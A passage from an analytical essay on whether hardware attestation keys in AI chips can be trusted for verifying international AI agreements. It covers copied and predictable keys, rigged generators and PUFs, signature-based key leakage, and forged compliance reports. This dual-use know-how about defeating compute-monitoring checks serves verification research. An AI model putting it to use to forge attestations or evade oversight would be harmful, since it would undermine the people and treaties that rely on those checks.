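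One firm doesn't necessarily have all these powers. A foundry can alter circuits but can't sign the designer's certificates or firmware. The designer can do both, and can also add a hidden function to the design before the foundry sees it.

### Why secrecy is necessary but not sufficient

The argument, premise by premise, is as follows:

1. A Verifier that relies on attestation infers from a valid signature that a certain genuine chip is running certain software.
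2. Anyone with a copy of the key can produce the same signature without the chip.
3. The inference is therefore unsafe unless the key is secret from the Prover and from everyone who might help it.
4. The inference also assumes that the certified key belongs to a real chip, that the chip measures its software truthfully, and that the software does what the Verifier thinks it does.
5. By issuing a certificate, signing firmware or altering a circuit, a manufacturer can make one of these assumptions false without learning the key.
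6. A secret key is therefore not sufficient.

The third step doesn't require the key to be secret from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer would never help the Prover, its copy doesn't help the Prover cheat, although the Prover may have its own reasons to object to the manufacturer having one. The Verifier has to judge how likely the manufacturer is to stay loyal, and to keep the key from thieves, for as long as the agreement lasts. RSA was presumably loyal to its customer Lockheed Martin, but data stolen from RSA was used in a 2011 attack on Lockheed Martin.

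Someone might also reject the first premise, since a Verifier doesn't have to rely on attestation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat the chips' own security features as one of six largely independent sources of evidence. They expect these features to offer the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but list untrusted suppliers among the "severe security challenges". The other sources include separate monitoring devices that both sides have vetted. If those work, a leaked chip key does less damage. The argument applies only to evidence that depends on the chips' signatures.

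Researchers have already obtained a false report from a chip without extracting its key. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* that brief physical access and a device with $159 of parts were enough to forge a TDX attestation. An Intel processor put a genuine signature on a report that identified their own virtual machine, which could have contained any back door, as an approved one. They name data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel access as possible routes to the hardware. In a verification agreement, the government may own the data centre and so not need to compel anyone.

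Bellemare lists six assumptions that users of such processors have to rely on: (1) the design is secure, (2) the processor was manufactured according to that design, (3) nobody learned the root key during production, (4) nobody can extract it afterwards, (5) computation doesn't leak secrets, and (6) nobody can forge attestations. Keeping the key from the manufacturer satisfies the third and part of the sixth.

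Keeping the key from the manufacturer is useful even if the manufacturer can forge attestations without it. Those forgeries require a certificate for a fictitious chip, a rogue firmware file, or a Trojan in the silicon, and two states that distrust each other can set up procedures to look for these. But a copied key may be just a few dozen bytes on a memory stick, and using it leaves no mark on the chip or in the signature.

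### Recording, logging and countersigning

The two states can take certification out of the manufacturer's hands by recording the chips' public keys themselves:

1. Inspectors from both states watch technicians install a machine, with no connection to the outside. Otherwise a computer elsewhere could answer for an empty box.
2. The inspectors send the chip a nonce from their own equipment, and the chip signs it.
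3. Both states record the public key, the serial number and the machine's position in the hall, and both sign the list.
4. From then on, the Verifier accepts a report only if its chain of certificates passes through a key on the list.

Something similar is already happening on a smaller scale. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only specific processors they know are in secure places, and report that several blockchain services are building such a system. Intel also suggests that operators show which machines are theirs by identifying the certificates they hold.

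The list lets the Verifier reject invented chips. Suppose inspectors record the public key *K* of a real chip, whose private key is *k*. The manufacturer later invents a chip with private key *k′* and public key *K′*, and signs a valid certificate for it. The Verifier rejects the report because *K′* isn't on the list.

Suppose instead that the manufacturer kept a copy of *k*. The Verifier sends a nonce, and a laptop signs it with *k*. The signature matches *K*, which is on the list because the inspectors recorded it from the real chip. The inspectors did nothing wrong, but their list only links a public key to a chip that existed on the day of the visit. It doesn't record how many copies of the private key exist.

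A copied key might be detected if the laptop holding it and the real chip both answered the same challenge. But a Prover that forges reports for its own chips would unplug the real chip to prevent this. Inspectors could return and test the chip in its rack, but that would prove only that it still has the key, not that it signed last month's reports.

The visit is more useful if the chip generates its key during it. Flashbots observes that firms that handled a chip earlier are less of a threat if the chip generates its key only when the operator receives the chip. A semi-honest manufacturer would then have had no key to copy.

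For chips that inspectors can't visit, a public log of certificates offers weaker protection. The manufacturer has to enter every device certificate in a register that anyone can read, and the Verifier rejects certificates that aren't in it. To stop later alterations, the log can be a chain of hashes:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, certificateᵢ)

Each value depends on the one before it, so changing or deleting an old entry changes every value that follows, and anyone who saved a later value will notice.

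The manufacturer can still certify a chip that doesn't exist, but it has to publish the certificate in the log. An auditor could then compare the number of certificates with the number of chips the foundry delivered. But a few thousand extra entries among millions might pass as chips that failed testing, and the auditor needs accurate production figures, which may have to come from the same firms. The log's readers also have to compare their copies, or its operator could show one version to the Verifier and another to everybody else.

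To guard against rogue firmware, the chip could require two signatures, one from the manufacturer and one from the Verifier. The start-up code would then reject any version that the Verifier's experts had not approved, even if the manufacturer had signed it. The experts would need the source code and a way to confirm that the finished firmware was built from it. Either side could also block an update, or delay the repair of a serious flaw by being slow to sign it.

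The requirement has to be in the chip's permanent start-up code, so it generally can't be added to processors that accept the manufacturer's signature alone. For those processors, the Verifier can keep its own list of approved firmware fingerprints and reject reports that contain any others. That would catch the rogue firmware only after it had started, and only if the permanent code measured it correctly. A manufacturer willing to alter the circuits can get around either safeguard, for example by adding a hidden function that accepts a third signature.

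| What the forger does | Joint list of public keys | Public log of certificates | Firmware signed by both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs with a copied key | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Invents a chip | Stops it | Exposes it, if someone counts the chips | No effect |
| Signs rogue firmware | No effect | No effect | Stops it, if the chip enforces the rule |
| Builds in a hidden function | No effect | No effect | Little effect |

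### If the signature algorithm fails

Someone can also obtain a private key by calculating it. Many chips sign with elliptic curves, where the two keys are related by

Q = d·G

G is a publicly known point on a curve, d is the private key, and Q, the public key, is the sum of d copies of G. The chip can compute Q in a few hundred steps by repeated doubling. On a 256-bit curve, the best published method for recovering d from Q with an ordinary computer takes around 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than any machine can perform. The secrecy of d therefore depends on nobody having found a much faster method or built a quantum computer large enough to run the known quantum method.

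If a method of calculating private keys from public keys appeared, it wouldn't matter how the key got into the chip. Sanctum's PUF, Apple's internal generator and a careful factory all produce a public key, which an attacker could use to calculate the private one. A joint list or a public log would give the attacker many public keys in one place, although chips disclose theirs to anyone who asks for an attestation. The attacker could also calculate the manufacturer's signing keys from its root and firmware certificates, and then certify chips that don't exist and sign firmware, as the manufacturer can.

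This became less hypothetical on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had discovered flaws in cryptography on which internet security depends. The flaws are in the mathematics, not in faulty programs. The companies name no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They say that they see no immediate threat to the public and that the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. Those standards replace public-key methods such as elliptic curves, which may be a hint that the flaws are in those methods, but the statement doesn't give outsiders enough information to determine whether a particular chip's signatures are at risk. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to the new standards several years from now, and have brought that forward to the first half of 2027.

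A newer signature algorithm may also be breakable. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No production system was affected. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that on a weaker version of HAWK the attack recovers keys within a few hours and signs messages of the attacker's choice. Anyone can run the code to check this. A state that found such an attack on a scheme in use would have good reason to keep it secret, and the signatures it forged would look the same as those made with a copied key.

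A company can move its websites to a new algorithm with a software update, but whether a chip can be moved the same way depends on what is in its fuses. If they contain a secret seed from which the chip derives its signing key, the derivation is one-way, so someone who has calculated the signing key still can't recover the seed. New firmware could then derive a key pair for a different algorithm from the same seed. But if the fused number is itself the private signing key, as the Device Identity Key appears to be on the H100, an attacker who has calculated it can repeat anything the chip derives from it. Nobody can reset the fuses, so the owner has to replace the chip unless it has another secret.

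Even a chip with a safe seed needs a new certificate. The manufacturer has to know that the new public key came from the genuine chip, and a signature with the old key no longer proves that once the old algorithm has failed. A manufacturer that had kept a copy of the seed could calculate the new public key itself, but one that hadn't would need to certify the new key before the old algorithm failed or send someone to the machine. Two states with a joint list would have the same choice, and if they waited too long, they would have to repeat the witnessed visit for every chip.

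The permanent start-up code is even harder to replace. If it checks firmware signatures with the broken algorithm and has no alternative built in, it will accept firmware from anyone who can forge the manufacturer's signature. RSA could send its customers new tokens, but a Prover in this position would have to replace the processors in its data centres.

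## Whether a dishonest manufacturer can be kept from knowing the key

Sanctum's design keeps the key from a manufacturer that builds the chip as specified, but a malicious manufacturer can rig the chip so that the key is predictable, and then calculate the key without touching the chip again. It can also let the chip generate a random key and make the chip leak it later, for example through its signatures. Careful engineering can prevent some leaks. Prediction is harder to deal with, because a predictable key can look exactly like a random one to everybody except the manufacturer.

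### A key that only looks random

Imagine a chip that should generate a 256-bit hardware unique key from electrical noise. The manufacturer has secretly replaced the noise with a calculation:

key = F(M, serial number)

M is a master secret, also 256 bits long, which the manufacturer chose and built into every chip. F is a keyed function of the kind used in ordinary encryption. Anyone who has M can compute F's outputs in a fraction of a second, but to everyone else they look random.

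An outsider guessing the key has 2²⁵⁶ possibilities to consider, the same as for a truly random key, but the manufacturer can recalculate any chip's key from M and the serial number. It therefore doesn't need to keep a file of keys, which an auditor might find.

Suppose a laboratory buys a million of these chips and somehow reads out all their keys. It counts the ones and zeros, searches for repeated patterns and trains an AI model to predict one key from the others, but finds nothing. Cryptographers call F a pseudorandom function if no feasible procedure can distinguish its results from random numbers noticeably better than guessing. A test that exposed the rigged chips would therefore be a successful attack on F, and the manufacturer can pick a function that has withstood decades of attempts to break it. A real laboratory would have even less information, since it would normally see only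 the chips' public keys.

Testers could request several random numbers from one chip, because F as written gives the same result every time. They could also heat the chip, because a genuine PUF gives slightly different readings when it is hot. But the manufacturer can get around these tests by adding a counter to the calculation or harmless noise to an imitation PUF, because it knows whatever the testers know about how a genuine circuit should behave.

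Processing the number further doesn't help either, since the manufacturer can apply the same processing to its own prediction. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) cites a general result that no fixed procedure that works only on the output of a single generator can make every rigged generator safe. The chip needs an outside input that the manufacturer can't predict, which is the idea behind keys that several parties make together.

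*Kleptography*, a set of lecture slides by Yung and Young, puts "Fix the Pseudorandom Generator" first in a list of simple attacks on sealed cryptographic devices. Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers with elliptic curves, had a related weakness. NIST approved it in 2007, and the standards bodies ANSI and ISO followed. The method relies on two fixed points on a curve. Whoever chose the points could have kept a number that links them, and could then have predicted the generator's later output from a short sample. *Cliptography*, a 2015 talk by Yung, Russell and colleagues, calls the method "backdoored". Cryptographers could see the danger because the method was public, but they could not have seen it in a circuit inside a sealed chip.

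### Generators that pass their tests

A manufacturer can tamper with a random number generator without replacing all of it. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) studied a design derived from the generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Foundries add small amounts of impurities, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. The researchers showed that changing the dopants in some existing transistors could make parts of the generator's memory hold fixed values, without adding any transistors or wires.

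The original generator produces 128-bit numbers, so a random guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. In the altered design, each number depended on far fewer unpredictable bits, and the attacker could choose how many. With only 32 such bits, the output still passed all of NIST's standard tests for randomness.

It passed because the generator's last step is encryption, which turns even very similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated. Designers include a step like this to even out flaws in the noise, and here it also hid the tampering.

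In the longer version of their paper, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) explain how the altered generator also passed the self-test that the chip runs each time it powers on. That test looks for manufacturing faults and ageing, and compares only a short checksum with the expected one. Intel had left the usual test connections out of the generator because an attacker might use them to reach the random numbers. This also denied inspectors access, leaving the self-test as the only functional check. Becker and colleagues demonstrated this on a design, and did not make or find an altered Intel processor.

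A key with 32 unknown bits has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. Someone who knows the fixed values can generate each candidate key pair and compare its public half with the one in the chip's certificate. At a million candidates a second, trying them all takes about 72 minutes, and finding the right key takes half that on average. At the same speed, a search through 128 unknown bits would take around 10²⁵ years. An outsider who doesn't know the fixed values can't narrow the search this way.

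So few possible keys would leave a trace that Becker and colleagues' tests weren't designed to find. If all the chips have the same fixed values, some will have the same key by chance. There would be about one matching pair among 100,000 chips, and more than 100 among a million. Two states that keep a joint list of public keys could find these duplicates by sorting the list. The manufacturer can make duplicates very unlikely, even among many millions of chips, by leaving 64 bits unknown. A state that could try a trillion keys a second would still finish the search in about seven months. Calculating keys from the serial number, as in the thought experiment, avoids both the duplicates and the search.

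A more recent experiment shows that processing can hide a bad source of randomness from statistical tests. In *Statistical Invisibility of a Physical Attack on QRNGs After Randomness Extraction*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a quantum random number generator that gets its randomness from fluctuations in a diode's light. When they added a regular electrical signal to the diode's power supply, the raw bits followed the signal closely, with a correlation of 0.91, and failed all 13 of the NIST tests that could be run on them. The researchers then applied a standard processing step that compresses every 2,048 bits to 1,024, and the result passed all 15 tests.

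Some unpredictability remained in the raw bits, and Chen and colleagues did not predict the processed output. They showed that a tester who sees only the final numbers can't tell a healthy source from a badly disturbed one. Testing the raw bits doesn't fully solve this, because even the undisturbed generator's raw bits failed two of the tests. They recommend monitoring the physical source while it runs. That would help against an outsider who interferes with an honest device, but a malicious manufacturer could connect the monitor to a genuine noise source and take the key from somewhere else.

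A rigged generator can't pass a certified randomness test just by imitating randomness. In these tests, a user sends challenges to a quantum device and checks the answers. Under certain assumptions about the device and about what ordinary computers can do, correct answers must contain fresh randomness, even if the user doesn't trust whoever built the device. *Applications of Certified Randomness* considers how to obtain private random numbers this way from a generator that may be malicious. One condition is that the generator can't communicate with the outside world. Today's AI processors contain no such device. A separate one could supply them with keys, but somebody could then copy the keys on their way into the chip.

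### PUFs that the manufacturer can predict

Bellemare describes PUFs as "manufacturer resistant" because the manufacturer can neither predict nor control the tiny variations they measure. This is true of a genuine PUF, but an outsider can't tell whether a chip contains one by sending it inputs and looking at the outputs.

Rührmair and van Dijk (2013), in *PUFs in Security Protocols*, call a circuit that only pretends to be a PUF a "bad PUF". Their simplest example contains a pseudorandom function and a short seed that the manufacturer knows. It has the same connections as a real PUF and its answers look as random, but the manufacturer can calculate all of them without having the chip. To check for this, an inspector would have to open the chip, which would destroy it, and might still miss a well-disguised circuit.

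When they wrote, Rührmair and van Dijk considered it infeasible in practice for a trusted body to certify that a PUF is genuine. They also argued that if inspectors could ever efficiently certify that a PUF contains nothing hidden, they could use the same methods on a chip that stores an ordinary key, and nobody would need the PUF. A PUF therefore doesn't remove the need to find out what the manufacturer built.

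They also write that the simple use of a PUF to store a key inside a device "appears less affected" by their attacks, most of which concern elaborate protocols in which two parties pass a PUF back and forth. This exception does little to help a Verifier. The owner of an ordinary device uses a PUF mainly to keep the key from thieves, but the Verifier is worried about the manufacturer, and a manufacturer who knows the seed can work out a stored key as easily as any other answer from the PUF.

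In Sanctum, a bad PUF would expose the secret even if the random number generator worked perfectly. The chip's public helper data are A and b = A·s + e, where e stands for the PUF bits and s for the secret. A manufacturer that can predict e adds it to b. Because 1 + 1 = 0 in this arithmetic, e cancels out:

b + e = A·s

That leaves at least 256 simple equations for the 128 bits of s, which a computer solves almost at once. In the earlier two-bit example, the chip published two zeros and the PUF bits were 1 and 0. Adding each published bit to its PUF bit gives 1 and 0. By the second equation, the second secret bit is 0. By the first, the two secret bits add to 1, so the first is 1. Lebedev and colleagues only assume this doesn't happen, so a manufacturer that rigs Sanctum's PUF learns the key just as one that rigs the generator does.

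Ostrovsky, Scafuro and colleagues (2013), in *Universally Composable Secure Computation with (Malicious) Physically Uncloneable Functions*, consider a stronger attacker, whose malicious PUF can be any device with the right inputs and outputs, including one that runs a program and remembers what people ask it. They still found a way for two parties who distrust each other to compute something together securely, using such devices and standard cryptographic assumptions. But they assume that a malicious PUF can't communicate with its maker after it changes hands, and they want each party to rely only on PUFs that it made itself or got from a source it trusts. An attesting chip has to send messages out, and in most arrangements at least one of the two states didn't make the chip.

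A hidden change can also lie dormant inside a real PUF. In *TroPUF*, Marcarelli and Rezaei (2026) simulated four PUF designs that compare the speed of signals along different paths. They added Trojans that stayed inactive until a trigger occurred, such as a particular sequence of inputs or a certain number of uses, and then either held the output at a fixed value or kept repeating an old answer. The results below are ranges across the four designs.

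| Measure | No Trojan | Dormant Trojan | After the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two chips' answers (ideal 50%) | 48.9–50.2% | 48.9–50.2% | 0.3–1.3% |
| Share of ones in the output (ideal 50%) | 48.7–50.1% | 48.7–50.1% | 99.1–99.9% |
| Answers that a trained model predicts correctly (guessing gives 50%) | 49.3–51.3% | 49.3–51.3% | 99.4–99.9% |

The dormant Trojans added a little circuitry but didn't show up in the usual quality measures or power estimates. But the simulation left out the physical variations that a real PUF measures, so an inactive circuit had little chance to disturb anything. The triggered Trojans are also too crude for a manufacturer that wants to learn keys secretly. Anyone who looked at the output after the trigger would notice that it hardly changed, and a chip whose PUF suddenly gave different readings could no longer regenerate its certified key.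 To learn the key, the manufacturer would need readings that are predictable at enrolment but still differ from chip to chip, as Rührmair and van Dijk's seeded circuit provides. *TroPUF* still shows that a chip can pass every test on the day of inspection and behave differently later.

### How a signature can leak the key

The manufacturer in the thought experiment takes a risk by building M into every chip, because a rival that opens one chip and finds M can calculate the keys of all the others. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Dark Side of Cryptography* likewise notes that if a generator uses a fixed seed, an engineer who discovers the seed can also work out the private key, so the attacker is no longer the only one who has it.

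Young and Yung (1996) described a way around this in *The Dark Side of “Black-Box” Cryptography*. The paper founded kleptography, the study of how a sealed cryptographic device can secretly leak information to its maker. The device contains only a public key, and the attacker keeps the matching private key elsewhere. The device encrypts its own secret with the public key and hides the result in its normal output, where it looks like random data. Someone who takes the device apart may find the public key and prove that somebody tampered with the design, but still can't read other devices' secrets.

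Many signature methods have room for hidden data because the chip has to choose a new random number for every signature. In the elliptic-curve method ECDSA, the chip has a private key, d, and picks a fresh secret number, k. It computes k·G, where G is the public point on the curve, and gets a number r from the result. If h is the hash of the message, it then computes

s = (h + r·d) / k

and publishes r and s as the signature. (This s has nothing to do with Sanctum's secret.) All the arithmetic is modular, which means that the chip keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed public number. Anyone who knows k can rearrange the formula:

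d = (s·k − h) / r

Everything on the right except k is public. With small numbers, let the fixed number be 13, and let d = 5, k = 3, r = 4 and h = 2. Then h + r·d is 22, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 13, and dividing 9 by k gives s = 3. Someone who knows that k is 3 computes 3·3 − 2 = 7 and divides it by 4. The result is the private key, 5, because 4 times 5 is 20, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 13.

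If the manufacturer can predict k, it can therefore work out the key d from a single signature, even if the chip generated d from perfect noise years earlier. A rigged generator that the chip uses only for signing is as damaging as one that creates the key.

The chip can also leak the key when k really is unpredictable. It can try several values of k and publish only a signature that happens to end in the right few bits. To send four bits, it needs 16 attempts on average, and 64 signatures then carry a 256-bit key. If the chip encrypts the key first, the final bits look random to everyone except the manufacturer. Every signature is valid, and the Verifier's ordinary check will accept it. (Gustavus Simmons, who worked on monitoring nuclear test bans, had already discovered that signatures can carry hidden messages.)

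Fixed-form signatures close this route because each message has exactly one valid signature under a given public key. If the chip changes even one bit to send hidden information, the signature fails. RSA signatures in their older standard form work this way.

Some elliptic-curve schemes offer a weaker protection, in which the chip calculates k from the private key and the message instead of choosing it at random. An honest chip then always gives the same signature for the same message, and a bad random number generator can't compromise it. But a malicious chip can use other values of k that also produce valid signatures, and only someone with the private key can detect this. NIST's post-quantum signature standards also allow many valid signatures for one message, so a chip that uses them can still leak information.

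Even a fixed-form scheme protects only the signature. Yung and colleagues point out that earlier work on algorithms with a single possible output assumed that nobody had tampered with key generation. This is a particular problem for RSA, whose public key is a large number that the chip computes from two secret primes. The chip has a lot of freedom in choosing the primes, and Young and Yung showed that it can use this freedom to hide the encrypted secret in the public key itself. The manufacturer then needs only the certificate to recover the secret, and it probably issued that certificate. The chip can also leak bits through other parts of an attestation, including any random number it adds to the report and the time it takes to reply.

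*Cliptography* (2016), the paper that followed the talk, proposes a stronger defence: a signature scheme that remains unforgeable even when an attacker has subverted every algorithm in it, including the one that generates keys. This improves on schemes that assume an honest key, but no algorithm can protect a chip if the manufacturer knows all its inputs, because the manufacturer can then repeat the whole calculation. The Verifier would also have to know that the chip uses the scheme and cannot leak the key in another way.

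A chip can leak its key through its power consumption instead of its messages. In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues altered two gates in a simulated encryption circuit. The circuit still computed correct results, but its power consumption now depended on secret data in a pattern known only to the Trojan's designer. Someone who knew the pattern could clearly identify the right key from power measurements. The common power-analysis attacks that the researchers tried worked no better than before, so a laboratory that tested the chip against them would have noticed no new weakness. The simulation left out electrical noise from the rest of the chip, which would make the measurement harder in practice.

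### Would a manufacturer do it?

None of this shows that any manufacturer has rigged its keys. In 2013, Becker and colleagues noted that nobody had found a hardware Trojan outside academic research. That is only weak evidence that manufacturers don't build them, because the usual tests would miss the Trojans described here.

A company acting on its own has good reasons not to try to learn its chips' keys. It would gain little from forging attestations, and it could lose most of its business if customers found out that it could forge them. But if a government orders the company to do it, the company may not be able to refuse, and the government can compensate it or keep the matter secret. The government would also be the one to benefit, since it may want to hide a forbidden AI project or read a rival's data. A government that cares about its chip exports would still hesitate to rig every chip.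 It might rig only the chips meant for data centres that the agreement covers, if it knew in time which chips those were. If an inspector found a weak generator, the company could call it a design error, which would be hard to disprove.

How many people would have to keep quiet depends on the stage at which the company makes the change. If it adds a keyed function to the main design, the engineers who review and test that part may notice it, and the design files will preserve the evidence. A later change involves fewer people. Schneier, in *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips*, points out that someone could make the dopant change when the foundry prepares its masks, the stencils that transfer a design to the silicon. Bellemare quotes a warning that a single malicious employee can compromise a component that ends up in many products. The need for silence is therefore a fair reason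 to doubt a company-wide plot, but not to doubt that a state might recruit one well-placed engineer. States can also punish people who talk. Their secrets do come out sometimes, but perhaps too late to help. The Intercept reported on stolen SIM keys about five years after the alleged thefts.

The foundry may also not understand what it is making. It normally receives layout files, which show shapes and wires but not which part generates keys. Becker and colleagues think working out the design and learning how the customer will test it are probably the main obstacles in practice. Adding new circuits to a finished layout is also difficult, because the foundry has to find room for them and connect them. These obstacles are serious for a foundry working alone, but not always decisive. In the power-consumption experiment, the researchers used simulation to find a suitable place for the Trojan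 without detailed knowledge of the circuit. A state can steal the missing information from the designer, or order the designer to supply it if the state controls both firms. Open designs such as Caliptra and OpenTitan also show the foundry what to look for.

The last objection is that a leaked key has to leave the building. Two states could agree to cut a data centre off from outside networks and let out only messages that both have inspected, which would make most leaks to an outside manufacturer much harder, even one backed by a state. Isolation doesn't help if the manufacturer can predict the key, because then nothing needs to leak. It doesn't fully stop leaks either, since the Verifier needs the chips' signed reports, and a signature that includes a random number can carry the key past both sides' inspectors. If the manufacturer is working with the Prover, the key doesn't have to leave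 at all, because the Prover's technicians are inside the building and can get it by measuring the chip's power consumption.

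## What each of two rival states has to fear from the other's chips

The danger of a copied key depends on which government the manufacturer answers to. A Prover that obtained the keys might forge proof of its own compliance, while a Verifier that obtained them might forge proof of a breach by the Prover. Under a treaty between equals, each state would be the Prover in its own data centres and the Verifier in its rival's, so each would have to fear both kinds of forgery.

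### What the Verifier fears and what the Prover fears

The Verifier mainly fears false proof of compliance, which a Prover with copied keys could use to hide the training of a forbidden model.

A designer that works with the Prover can also cheat without using a key, by understating how fast its chip is. Baker and colleagues raise this problem for checks that add up a data centre's declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each of which can do 50% more work than its data sheet states. The Prover can declare enough approved work to fill them at the official speed and still have spare capacity equal to 5,000 chips at that speed. The Verifier can estimate a new chip's speed by comparing it with familiar chips, or get a more exact figure by taking samples apart.

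The Prover has more to worry about:

- **Spying.** Someone with a chip's hardware unique key can read the files that the chip has sealed, if they can get hold of them. They may also be able to impersonate the chip inside the data centre. If one machine sends a secret AI model to another only after checking its attestation, an intruder on the network could pass the check with a copied key and receive the model.
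- **Sabotage.** Rogue firmware or a hidden circuit could introduce small errors into the Prover's calculations, or make the chips fail early.
- **Remote shutdown.** A hidden function could switch the chips off during a crisis.
- **False evidence of a breach.** The Verifier could produce a signed report of something that never happened.

Keeping the key secret helps prevent spying and false evidence, but does little about sabotage or shutdown, because these require control over the chip's behaviour. Some proposals would even build in a shutdown. Under "offline licensing", a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a signed licence. If the Verifier signs the licences, it can stop a data centre whether or not the data centre has broken the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that a few of the Prover's own chips could issue the licences while the Verifier watches the traffic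 to and from them. The Verifier would then know about every licence but couldn't refuse one. The Prover would still need to keep spare licensing chips in a safe place, in case someone sabotaged the others.

A Verifier that has copied the key of a chip in the Prover's data centre can easily make false evidence against the Prover. It picks a nonce, writes the fingerprint of forbidden software into a report, signs the report with the copied key and shows it to other governments, who find the signature valid. The nonce doesn't protect the Prover, because the Verifier chose it.

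An innocent Prover would say that the report is forged, but a guilty Prover would say the same about a genuine one. If other governments think the Verifier might have a copy of the key, they can't tell whether the Prover or the Verifier is lying, and a real violation may go unpunished. The two states could reduce the problem by keeping a joint record of every report that leaves the data centre and ignoring any report that isn't in it.

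### How the fears change with the maker

| Who made the chip | Who could most easily get its key | What the Verifier fears | What the Prover fears | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Prover's industry | The Prover | Forged compliance, understated speed | Little from the chip itself | Huawei chips in China, NVIDIA chips in the United States |
| The Verifier's industry | The Verifier | Little from the maker, but the Prover may extract keys | Spying, sabotage, shutdown, false evidence | NVIDIA chips in China |
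| A third country's industry | Whichever state has more influence there, or a spy in the factory | Forged compliance, if the Prover gets the key | All four, if the Verifier gets the key or controls the maker | Fabrication in Taiwan, in part |
| Both states together | Neither, if the joint procedures work | A function hidden by the Prover's engineers | A function hidden by the Verifier's engineers | No AI processor so far |

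Suppose American officials have a copy of one NVIDIA chip's key. If the chip is in Texas and China is the Verifier, the officials can use the key to forge proof that the United States is complying. If the chip is instead in Shanghai and the United States is the Verifier, they can forge proof that China is cheating. China is harmed in both cases, first as Verifier and then as Prover, so if both countries used only NVIDIA chips, China would bear nearly all the risk from the manufacturer.

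China already has many American-designed chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. China can also buy some chips legally. New licensing in January 2026 reopened a route for sales of the H200, a successor to the H100, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

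China may have more to fear from chips it buys legally than from smuggled ones. When a manufacturer makes a model for the Chinese market, it knows early on where those chips will go, so a government that wanted to rig only China's chips could rig that model. Smuggled chips would be harder to target because the manufacturer expected them to end up elsewhere. But China would have to admit to having the smuggled chips before inspectors could put them on a joint list.

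The United States couldn't be entirely sure of NVIDIA's loyalty either. In December 2026, PBS News' *Nvidia and China agreed to ‘non-public’ conditions for key technology, testimony shows* reported testimony by the company's top lawyer that NVIDIA had accepted non-public conditions to get Chinese regulators to approve a deal. The article doesn't link the conditions to chip keys, but an American inspector who relied on NVIDIA's signatures would want to know what the company had promised. The Prover may also extract keys from chips in its own buildings without the maker's help.

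**Chinese-designed chips in China.** Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips. If Huawei kept copies of its chips' keys, or the Chinese government ordered it to start, an American Verifier could not rely on the chips' reports. The Chinese Prover would have little to fear from Huawei and would worry more about any monitoring equipment the Verifier brought into the building.

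**Fabrication in Taiwan.** Harack and colleagues point out that Taiwan's TSMC dominates the production of the most advanced chips. An NVIDIA chip made there belongs in two rows of the table, because an American company designs it and signs its certificates and firmware, while a foundry in a third country makes the silicon. Taiwan also has a stake in the rivalry, since China claims the island and the United States sells it weapons. Chinese officials may suspect that Washington could persuade the foundry to alter chips bound for China. American officials may worry about a Chinese agent among the foundry's staff, or about who would control the factories after an invasion.

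Harack and colleagues think that rival states may need to design and build the hardware central to a verification scheme together, so that neither can secretly add anything to it. For the most advanced chips, this would mean letting a rival watch NVIDIA and TSMC at work. Both firms owe their lead partly to trade secrets, and their home governments would treat a leak as an economic and perhaps a military threat. A joint project would be easier with a small, simple security chip than with an AI processor. Even then, each side would have to check the other's engineers, and someone would have to run the machine that loads the keys.

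### Two studies on untrusted makers

Baker and colleagues expect untrusted suppliers to be a particular problem between the United States and China. Hardware security research often assumes a hostile foundry or test house, but less often a hostile designer. Many of the computer security experts they interviewed said AI verification differs from the problems they usually study. In most commercial settings, somebody can trust the designer or the cloud company. In a treaty, a government could direct the designer, the foundry, the cloud company and the user to deceive the Verifier together.

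If a chip's designer is untrusted, the states need a safe way to generate each chip's private key and a way to prevent the designer from misusing its authority to sign firmware. Baker and colleagues recommend revocation, which means cancelling a key so that devices and checkers no longer accept it. They note that revocation is common in cryptographic systems and stops a stolen key from being a permanent weakness.

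Revocation suits the firmware problem better than the copied-key problem. The two states can cancel the designer's firmware key on the first day, without catching anybody misusing it, but they can't usefully cancel a copied chip key until they know that somebody has copied it. After cancelling the firmware key, they can give someone else authority over the firmware. If they give it to the Verifier alone, the Prover has to worry about rogue firmware, so both would want a say.

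The states can also produce the list of approved firmware fingerprints themselves instead of leaving it to the designer. Baker and colleagues suggest that they do this together, by simulating a correct start-up on a computer that keeps both sides' information confidential.

If none of this makes the existing chips trustworthy, replacing them would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues give the example of 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, or $120 billion.

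Harack and colleagues describe "liveness pings", regular challenges from the Verifier that each chip answers with its private key. They are meant to show that the chip is still operating with its original root of trust, the key on which its other security features depend. If the Prover took a chip to a laboratory to tamper with it, the chip would miss its next challenge. But if the Prover had a copy of the key, a laptop could answer every challenge while the chip was in the laboratory.

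Pings are therefore most useful when the chip's maker answers to the Verifier, as with NVIDIA chips in China, because the Prover would itself have to extract the key. They are much weaker for Huawei chips in China, where the Prover might get the keys from the factory.

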